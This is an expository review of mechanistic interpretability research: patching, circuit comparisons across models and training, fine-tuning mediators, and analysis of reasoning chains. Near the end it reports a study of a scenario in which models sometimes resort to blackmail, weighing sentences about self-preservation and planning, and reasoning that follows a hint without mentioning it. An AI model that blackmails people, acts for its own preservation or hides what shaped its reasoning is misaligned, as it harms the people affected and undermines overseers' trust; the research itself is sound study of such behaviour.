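Head 9 of layer 9 is a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small, but researchers don't expect the head with that number in another model to do the same job. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, and the order doesn't affect the sum, so two networks could contain identical heads under different numbers. The claim that two models solve a task with "the same mechanism" can therefore mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

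| What stays the same | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Positions: the same heads and MLP blocks carry the effect | Patch each component in both models and compare the effects position by position. This is mainly useful for versions of one model, such as checkpoints (copies saved during training). |
| Roles: the same kinds of component do the work, wherever they are | Show that the components read and write the same sort of information, and that patching them changes the output in both models. |
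| Algorithm: both models compute the same intermediate variables and combine them in the same way | Swap those variables and check that both models respond as predicted, including on prompts where rival algorithms give different answers. |

The attention head at a given position in a model can change function during training. Two models can also have the same kinds of head but connect them differently, or depend on them to different degrees.

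### One family at many stages of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints from a run of 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The four tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun to match a name.

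The roles appeared on a similar schedule in models of every size. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and Name Mover Heads between 2 and 8 billion, just before or as they learned IOI. Some individual heads gradually lost the behaviour that had made them useful, but the model's performance held up. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists when different heads take over its steps. They also conclude that small and large models use similar algorithms, though larger models tend to have larger circuits.

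This is better evidence about roles than about algorithms. The claim about algorithms rests on IOI, which was tested with 70 sentences, and all the models came from one family. Components with the same role can also have opposite effects. Pythia has heads of the same type as GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the scores of repeated names that the model already expects. But in Pythia this lowers the wrong name's score, which helps with the task.

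Training now often continues far beyond 300 billion tokens. Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They again measured reuse, this time counting only components that recurred in at least 95% of a task's examples. Reuse was 44–67% within the first 32 billion tokens, depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main run, it was 19–26% for IOI and below 20% for every other task.

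For most of this period the model couldn't do most of the tasks. Its accuracy on addition, school science questions and questions about colours stayed near chance until a final phase of training on curated data. The results therefore don't show that stable mechanisms broke up. The components that recurred reliably at the start may have been ones the model needed for any prompt.

The IOI results are easier to interpret. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run, removing the IOI circuit (here drawn from the top 30% of components) lowered accuracy more than removing random components did. The difference was 50–70% of normal accuracy, but it fell to 9–13% after the final phase, which added only about 51 billion tokens. Evidently, a short stage of training on new data can change how much a model depends on a circuit, even one that has mattered for trillions of tokens.

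### The same kinds of head in other families

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu grouped heads by where they attend, replaced each group's outputs with their means, and counted how often the right name was still the most likely next word in IOI sentences. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

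| Model | Normal accuracy | Previous Token Heads removed | Name Mover Heads removed | S-Inhibition Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. Xu concludes that the method carries over from one model to another but finds a different circuit in each.

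Other results in the same experiments make the models look more alike. In Pythia, removing the Name Mover Heads and the S-Inhibition Heads together lowers accuracy by 53 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects (26 points). So the Name Mover Heads do contribute, although removing them alone doesn't show this. In OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition Heads hardly affects accuracy but cuts the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so whether this group seems important depends on the outcome measure. The three models may share these roles and differ mainly in which ones they can do without.

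Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small is also surprisingly low. The model prefers the right name on 57% of Xu's prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. A difference in prompts or procedure probably affects the comparison.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares circuits between models by matching features whose activations correlate, then calculating the Jaccard overlap of their connections. Between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, the overlap was 0.82 for modular arithmetic and 0.74 for factual questions. Between GPT-2 and Llama, it was 0.68 and 0.49. This suggests that related models have more similar circuits, and that arithmetic circuits differ less between models than factual ones. However, correlated activations show only that two features respond to the same inputs. To show that they play the same role, researchers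 would have to patch both and compare the effects.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of a model's attention layers affects its circuits more than the model's size does. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at that token and earlier ones, then uses the resulting weights to mix the value vectors at those tokens. Each head computes its own keys and values in standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, while several heads share them in the grouped-query attention of Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and 2 sets of keys and values per layer, so 6 heads share each set.

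Venkatesh removed heads from three models in each family, starting with the most important heads, and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage. The factual questions in the table are those that all three models in a family could answer.

| Model | IOI | Completing a repeated sequence | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
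| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M never learned the repeated-sequence task, so its figure there means little.)

The Qwen2.5 models need fewer removals, which Venkatesh attributes to their shared keys and values. If that is right, many large models should be easier to study than expected for their size, because most of the leading ones share keys and values in some form.

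Part of the difference, though, arises because disabling one shared set in Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts six heads at once, while each removal in Pythia-1.4B disrupts only one. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 × 2 = 56 such sets, and Pythia-1.4B has 24 × 16 = 384 separate heads. A fairer comparison would remove Pythia's heads in groups of six. Sharing may well make a model easier to disable with one intervention, but that doesn't mean a single head performs the task.

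Another doubt is that the most important head in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, for both IOI and factual recall, is in layer 0, the first layer, where damage may disrupt the processing of any text. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that removing random heads from layer 0 lowered performance by an average of 57.5 percentage points on a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Venkatesh compared the top IOI head with random heads from the middle layers, so the comparison can't rule out general damage. Such damage could also explain why the same Qwen2.5 heads dominated for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a stable circuit.

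The Pythia counts also depend on the prompts. On all the facts that Pythia-6.9B could answer, including harder ones, it took 4 removals instead of 93. On the IOI prompts, the right name scored only 0.41 logits above the wrong one in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 4.00 in Pythia 1B on Xu's prompts. When the gap is only 0.41, a drop of 0.33 counts as 80% damage.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts had different formats too. Pythia also runs attention and the MLP block in parallel, while Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence. The first MLP block in Qwen2.5 therefore receives the output of the layer 0 heads, which might explain the damage even if grouped-query attention plays no part.

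Venkatesh reports that factual recall changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5. The top head moves from layer 4 to layer 0, but it is unclear whether the circuit also became more concentrated, because the text lists eight removals for the smallest model and the results table lists one. Venkatesh notes that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it. Removing random sets of heads in layer 0 would be an easier first check.

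### Circuits during fine-tuning

Patching can also compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Researchers run both on the same prompt and insert an activation from the fine-tuned model into the original, so the cause being studied is a change in weights rather than in the prompt. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues used this method to study entity tracking, a model's ability to follow which object is where. According to *Specialist Mediators*, they traced the improvement from fine-tuning to a step in a circuit that the model already had.

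Newer results suggest that fine-tuning often does more than strengthen existing components. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. They treated individual weight matrices as components, and measured how far a circuit had moved by

distance = Σ |effect of connection after − effect of connection before|

where the sum runs over all connections. For a task of completing repeated sequences, the distance in Mistral-7B was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLP blocks (both in units of 0.00001). For one set of factual questions it was 1.20 and 0.41. Attention circuits thus moved more than MLP circuits, and in attention the distance was larger for the skill than for the facts. Circuits moved even when the training data contained only prompts that the model already answered correctly.

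Some of this distance may be estimation error. The formula doesn't subtract the difference that two searches on an unchanged model would produce. For the arithmetic task, attention scores from two random samples of the data correlated at only about 0.45. Repeating the search on the original model would show how much of the distance comes from training.

Circuits are commonly used to locate the components behind a task, so that only those are fine-tuned and everything else is frozen. Chen and colleagues then tested this approach. For arithmetic in Mistral-7B, training 800 located components gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but training 800 random components worked about as well. They argue that the located circuit goes out of date during training, because components that will matter later look unimportant at the start and get frozen.

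Chen and colleagues varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000 and found the best results at 3,000 to 3,500, which is nearly 80% of all the components they could have chosen, so the method hardly locates anything at that size. Even this optimum is doubtful, because arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 with located components and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random ones. The experiment also can't show whether locating components protects the model's other abilities, because accuracy on the four-option science questions used to measure them was 0.24–0.27 throughout, about the same as guessing.

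To test their explanation more directly, they fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then trained only those components in the original model. This worked substantially better for arithmetic. The method isn't practical, because it requires a full fine-tuning run to learn which components to train, but the result supports the idea that the original circuit was out of date.

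Chen and colleagues also suggest why other studies have found localisation useful. Those studies mostly edit or remove factual knowledge, which depends more on MLP blocks, whose circuits move less. The evidence for this is weak. When they trained Mistral-7B to forget a set of biology questions, the share of questions it no longer answered correctly was 0.736 with located components and 0.716 with random ones. For the repeated-sequence skill, the figures were 0.955 and 0.952. The advantage of located components was larger for the facts, as predicted, but by less than two percentage points.

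### Does a mediator show where to change a model?

A component can mediate an effect that training created even if training didn't change that component's weights. Suppose component A computes u = w_A · x and a later component B outputs w_B · u. In the base model, w_A is 0 and w_B is 1. Fine-tuning changes only w_A, to 1, so for x = 1 the output rises from 0 to 1. Inserting the fine-tuned activation of either A or B into the base model also raises its output to 1, so both are mediators. Copying A's fine-tuned weight into the base model has the same effect, but copying B's does nothing because fine-tuning didn't change it.

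The example also shows why a change can work in more than one place. We could double the fine-tuned model's output by doubling either weight. Even if we know that a signal passes through B, we don't know whether B is a better place to edit than A. This problem also arises in practice. According to *Specialist Mediators*, Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that causal tracing, the noise-based form of denoising, doesn't necessarily predict the best layer for editing a fact.

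Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separate the two questions by patching weights as well as activations. They compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, such as to write the whole answer in capital letters. First they found the average difference that an instruction makes to the residual stream of the trained model. They then measured how closely any activation points in that direction, and called this score F. For a component c, the effect of patching its weights is

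effect of c = [F(base model with c's trained weights) − F(base model)] / [F(trained model) − F(base model)]

averaged over prompts. An effect of 1 means that the new weights of one component fully restore the signal.

For the capital letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out MLP neurons in early layers, with limited overlap. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons create the signal and the heads collect and route it. To support this, they traced which neurons feed the top 20 heads and found that weight patching had also picked out 35% of those neurons on average.

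Two features of the method may exaggerate the contrast. Sun and colleagues replaced only the query and output weights of attention heads, because heads can share keys and values. They would therefore miss a change in the key or value weights. Weight patching also leaves the rest of the model in its base state, just as denoising leaves the rest of the model in its counterfactual state. This favours early components, because a late component whose new weights work only on new signals from earlier layers would show little effect.

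The scores were still useful for merging models. Sun and colleagues merged several 13-billion-parameter models, each specialised in mathematics, code or following instructions, and gave each model more influence over the components where its new weights scored highest. On average, this worked better than the other merging methods they tried.

*Specialist Mediators* tests whether activation patching can find the components that fine-tuning changed. It fine-tunes only three of the 16 heads in a small transformer, so the right answer is known. Patching found these three heads exactly. Choosing the heads whose activations had changed most did too, even when random changes to other heads' weights added noise. This simpler method did worse than patching when the paper added three distractors, copies of the changed heads with their influence on the output reduced to 5%. Its Jaccard overlap with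 the right answer was then 0.48, compared with 0.80 for patching. The 0.80 is an average over five runs, and would result from three perfect runs and two with one wrong head each.

Patching thus has an advantage when large activation changes have little effect on the output. But this test used a tiny network and had a known answer, and fine-tuning usually changes every weight.

The study traced Pythia-410M's gains on MMLU and PubMedQA to a few components, but it measured those gains by the probability of the reference answer, including the marker that ends it. That marker accounted for 89% of the gain on MMLU and about 60% on PubMedQA. After fine-tuning, the model still scored at chance on MMLU and answered "yes" to 99.7% of the PubMedQA questions. The components may therefore have more to do with giving a short answer and stopping than with general or biomedical knowledge.

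The study also explains why finding mediators may not help with training. Let L be how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model's output. Then some update limited to the chosen components achieves

loss ≤ fine-tuned model's loss + L · (patching gap + training gap)

The patching gap is the distance between the outputs of the patched model and those of the fully fine-tuned model. The training gap is the distance between the patched model and the closest imitation of it that updating the patched components can produce. A good patching result suggests that the patching gap is small but gives no information about the training gap.

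Patching was not a reliable guide to which layers to train. The study trained small add-on updates to selected layers of Pythia-410M, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. On school mathematics problems, the average loss was 1.310 for layers chosen by patching, 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 when the update was spread over every layer. On MMLU and PubMedQA, the layers chosen by patching did slightly better than random ones, but by less than the variation between training runs. The comparison may somewhat understate how useful patching is, because the study chose layers by their attention heads although MLP blocks had ranked among the most important components.

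### How large are the models tested so far?

Most of these results come from models with 400 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest circuit comparison involves a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in which the standard techniques still worked but the researchers only partly understood the components they found.

Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't say exactly how much larger those models are. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a 2025 model with public weights, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the largest models above and 77 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter ones. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, and the only model of that type covered here is OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters.

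Researchers also have to rely more on estimates when models are larger. Sun and colleagues needed about 25 hours on three graphics cards to patch the weights of every neuron in a 3-billion-parameter model, and about 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient-based estimate took under 30 seconds in both cases, but it correctly identified 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one.

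## Can the method handle open-ended tasks?

In most experiments so far, the model had to supply one word at the end of a short prompt, and researchers knew the right word in advance. People mostly use language models for longer work, such as explaining, advising and programming. This work rarely meets the five requirements of a standard patching study, and each requirement can go unmet even for a pair of prompts as simple as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

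| What the study needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Two prompts that differ in one respect | The landmarks are in different cities, but they also differ in country, age and purpose. |
| Tokens that line up position by position | If the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, splits "Colosseum" into three and "Louvre" into two, every later word is at a different position in the two prompts. |
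| A one-token answer | The model may continue with "the centre of Rome". |
| A competing answer | "Paris" is an obvious alternative to "Rome", but a request to describe the Colosseum has no single wrong answer to compare with a right one. |
| One number to score | A logit difference sums up a choice between two words, but a description can be accurate, badly written and too long all at once. |

### Answers with more than two options

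Recent studies often choose tasks that avoid these problems. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), for example, covers only single-word predictions.

The restriction to two options dates from the first study of this kind, in which Vig and colleagues compared only "he" with "she". After "The nurse said that", these two words have a combined probability of 25.5%, so their score leaves out almost three-quarters of the model's prediction. The researchers acknowledged that their datasets treat gender as binary, and ran further tests with singular "they" as a neutral pronoun and "person" as a neutral noun.

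The Greater-Than task has many correct answers. If a war began in 1732, any two-digit ending from 33 to 99 is correct, and GPT-2 small can write each ending as one token. Vaidyanathan and colleagues left Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 out of this task because those models don't produce the ending as a single token. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, left out Llama-3-8B because its tokenizer didn't fit the task. If a model writes one digit at a time, its next token may not show whether the answer is correct, since a 3 could begin 33, which is correct, or 31, which isn't. These models may compare years well, but the usual score can't measure that, so the evidence from this task comes mainly from older models.

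*Beyond Patching* (2026) uses two workarounds. For the Greater-Than task, it adds up the probabilities of all valid endings. For answers several tokens long, it scores only the first token. This second workaround fails if the right and wrong answers begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" may, because the logit difference is then zero whatever the patch does.

A variable with many values needs a different test. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) patches activations between addition prompts with different sums, and counts a patch as successful only if the model then gives the other prompt's sum. A patch that only disrupts the model will rarely pass this test. But the study uses only pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly without patching, and it still reads the answer from one token.

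Researchers can also measure a patch's effect without a correct answer to compare against. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that the model could recall the fact. The study therefore measured how much each patch changed the whole next-token distribution, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This works on any prompt, but a large divergence doesn't show whether the patch changed the fact or only the phrasing.

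### Prompts of unequal length

Automatic circuit searches usually avoid the alignment problem by adding up each connection's scores over all token positions. Opposite scores at different positions can then cancel, and a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Letting opposite scores cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, and favouring many small effects changed 17.5%. Changing only the data changed 3.9% and 3.6%, respectively.

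They therefore score each connection separately at each position, including the connections through which attention heads move information between positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, they use a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the span "Subject", although they differ in length. The search then has four steps:

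1. Estimate the score of every connection on each prompt's own tokens.
2. Add up the scores that connect the same two spans, and average the totals over the prompts.
3. Build a circuit whose positions are spans.
4. To test it on a new prompt, convert each span back into that prompt's tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote schemas and applied them to the prompts. Haklay and colleagues tested the circuits on Greater-Than, IOI and a pronoun task based on Winobias, counting how often the circuit and the full model predicted the same token. Circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement with far fewer connections than circuits that didn't. Claude's schemas did about as well as human ones when Claude was also told which tokens most influenced the model under study.

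The method requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, so it works better for variations on a sentence than for ordinary conversation. Summing scores within a span can also bring back the cancellation the method is meant to prevent. A schema aligns the examples with one another, but patching still needs a replacement value for every token in each example.

### When a patch changes the text

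Longer answers are harder to analyze because each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next. A patch that changes one token therefore also changes the input for every later token.

Suppose a component directly affects only whether a reply begins with "Sure" or "Sorry", and a patch raises the probability of "Sorry" from 10% to 60%. The model refuses 90% of the time after "Sorry" and 5% of the time after "Sure". The patch therefore raises the refusal rate from 13.5% to 56%, although the component affects later words only through the first. If we fix the text of the reply, the component's effect on every later word is zero. Both results are correct, but the 42.5-point rise includes the model's response to the changed first word.

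*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) works through the same choice for AI agents, which make decisions through a series of model calls, searches and tool uses. In a simulated example, the outcome is the average of two steps, a retrieval and a tool call, each equal to 0 or 1. Two other steps don't affect the outcome. The tool call copies the retrieval 90% of the time. In the recorded run both are 1, so the outcome is 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome after redrawing one step at random.

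| Step redrawn | Later steps redrawn afresh | Later steps redrawn with the same random numbers | Later steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When we redraw the later steps with fresh randomness, the first irrelevant step looks as important as the retrieval, because the retrieval comes after it and is redrawn too. The error comes from comparing many new runs with one recorded run. If we also redraw the later steps many times without changing the step in question, and use the average result as the baseline, the effects become 0, −0.45, 0 and −0.05.

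Fixing the later steps isolates the retrieval's direct effect. But when the retrieval changes to 0, the tool call stays at 1, which would normally happen only one time in ten. Reusing the random numbers avoids this problem. However, in the one run in ten where the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, the retrieval's direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel exactly, so its total effect is zero. With generated text, it is also hard to reuse the same randomness once the two versions diverge.

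### Fixed text, sampled text and judges

| Way of scoring | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed continuation | How much more or less likely the patch makes one particular text | It ignores other ways of expressing the same thing, and the patched model may be reading text it would never have written. |
| Many sampled continuations | How often the patched model behaves in a certain way | It combines the mediator's effect with the consequences of the new text, and needs many runs. |
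| Judge model | Whether a text fits a written description, such as "refuses the request" | The result depends on the description and on the judge's errors. |

Sampling is usually combined with a judge, because a person or program has to label the samples. If half of 100 samples show a behaviour, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so detecting small effects requires many more samples.

Scoring a fixed text is cheaper because the log probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens:

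log P(response) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the response)

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, treat each position in a response as a separate patching experiment. They compare a normal model with a version that refuses or complies because a vector has been added to its activations. Both versions read the same text, so the tokens line up automatically. The outcome at each position is the logit difference between the two versions' top tokens. The average includes only positions where the vector changes the top token.

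Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use fixed texts to rank attention heads and a judge model to test the ranking. They write pairs of prompts with contrasting long responses, such as prose and verse, and rank the heads by how far patching them shifts the model towards the contrasting response. They then intervene on the top heads, let the model write freely, and ask the judge whether the text expresses the concept, makes sense and answers the prompt. They tested refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over many settings, the success rate was 40% with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by classifiers trained to detect the concept, and 27% with random heads.

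That advantage is real but modest, and it measures how useful the heads are for controlling the model, not whether the model normally uses them to produce verse. For sycophancy, intervening on a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. Success rates fell on new datasets, to 10–30% for sycophancy and 40–80% for refusal.

A program can check whether an answer follows some kinds of instructions, so no judge is needed for them. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches activations only while the model reads the prompt, lets the model write a new answer, and checks by rule whether that answer now satisfies an instruction. This measures the patch's full effect on an objective outcome, but only for instructions that a rule can verify.

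### Chains of reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and circuits found from one-token answers may not matter much when they do. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched every attention head of Gemma-4-26B on questions with two options. Setting the three strongest heads to zero reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model reasoned first. Removing the same heads also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, where the answer is a grid of coloured cells, by more than removing three random heads did.

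Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations from chain-of-thought reasoning. They saved the residual stream at each token of a worked solution to a school mathematics problem. They then inserted one saved state at a time at the last token of a prompt that asked only for the answer, and let the model write freely.

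| Model | Direct answers right | Right after reasoning | Problems where at least one patch gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because a solution of 100 tokens allows about 1,600 patches. If each had only an independent 1% chance of working by luck, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The average success rate is more informative, and in Llama it was between 18% and 33%, depending on the layer. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of those patches still worked.

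They conclude that a single state can contain enough information to solve the problem. The patch may instead trigger step-by-step reasoning, so that the model solves the problem in the text it then generates. Two of their results fit this explanation. Patches from the first quarter of a solution worked more often than patches from the last quarter (33.6% and 22.0% in Llama), although less of the problem had been solved by then. Patches from verbs often led the model to write out its reasoning and succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers used in calculations. Patching in states from the reasoning about a different problem would help to separate the two explanations, because those states could trigger reasoning but would not contain the solution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) classifies states by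 whether such patches lead to the right answer, so its labels may also identify states that trigger reasoning rather than states that contain the solution.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, avoid new text by scoring a fixed answer. They replace the states at the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning, and record how far the answer's log probability falls. They then do the same at an equal number of random other tokens. For each layer,

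index = (fall at reasoning tokens − fall at other tokens) / (sum of the two falls)

The index is set to 0 if the result is negative or both falls are tiny. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the index averaged 0.082 across layers for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger phi-4 and 0 for Qwen3-4B.

This result doesn't show that Qwen3-4B ignores its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that earlier layers may already have copied the information from the reasoning tokens to other positions. A run without reasoning also has no reasoning tokens, so the result depends on how the method pairs positions across runs. The study is small, with heatmaps covering 20 prompts per model. Its table gives identical figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, which suggests a copying error.

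A model's written reasoning can be the mediator. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They then copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. Comparing these answers with the ones the model gave with neither the hint nor the copied text measures the hint's PIE through the reasoning. Across 40 questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences.

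Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that the hint biases the reasoning in many small steps. But they picked one chain per question by hand, and each had ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Copying any reasoning that leads to an answer would probably make that answer more likely, whether or not a hint had shaped the reasoning. Chains that reached the same answer without the hint would be a useful comparison.

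Macar and colleagues also studied single sentences, in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations, and a judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories. Removing a sentence often isn't enough to measure its effect, because the model may write the same thing again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a related problem, that some kinds of sentence are usually replaced by similar ones, and filters the samples for replacements with a different meaning. Macar and colleagues use a stricter filter, keeping only continuations in which the model never repeats the idea. With this filter, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences that made plans had more. However, the filter selects continuations by what happens after the intervention, so the ones that remain may differ in other ways too.

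### Who chooses the variables?

In every patching study, someone has to decide what to vary and what to call it. Vig and colleagues "set gender" by changing "nurse" to "man", which also removes the profession. Changing "nurse" to "carpenter" would keep a profession and vary the stereotype. Either edit could be called a test of gender, but researchers might well find different components depending on which they used.

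Researchers also have to choose how to identify outcomes. Earlier studies often identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, whereas Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used a judge model and compared its decisions with a person's. The two agreed on 82–95% of responses, depending on the task. Researchers must even choose what "the most important step" means. In Mahale's example, one rule selects the last step that could still change the outcome, and another selects the step with the largest effect when the randomness stays the same. The two rules gave different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs.

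Automation can take over some of these decisions. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches between two runs of the same prompt, one correct and one hallucinated, so nobody has to write a counterfactual prompt, though someone still has to define what counts as a hallucination. Macar and colleagues grouped the sentences that Qwen3-8B wrote while assessing job applications, and found that calling a candidate overqualified was among the common reasons that counted against an interview. They didn't have to propose that factor in advance, but they did choose the number of groups, the measure of similarity and the job applications.

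Automated hypotheses can also group together tokens that the model may treat differently. Without information about which tokens influenced the model, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in the Greater-Than task into one span. A circuit built on that schema can't show whether the model treats the century and the last two digits differently. When Claude was given information about token influence, it separated them, as the human schema did. Higher faithfulness can be a reason to prefer one schema over another, but Haklay and colleagues point out that there is no agreed correct schema to compare them with.

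Automation therefore widens the range of hypotheses but still depends on human choices. Many of these choices are now in the instructions, the example prompts and the model that proposes hypotheses, where readers can easily miss them. Publishing the instructions and the judge's definitions lets readers see these choices, and repeating the analysis with independently written definitions shows how much the results depend on them. A study should also report how many hypotheses the system proposed. If it tries a hundred variables and reports the one that patching supports, the result needs the same correction for multiple tests as a search over a hundred attention heads.
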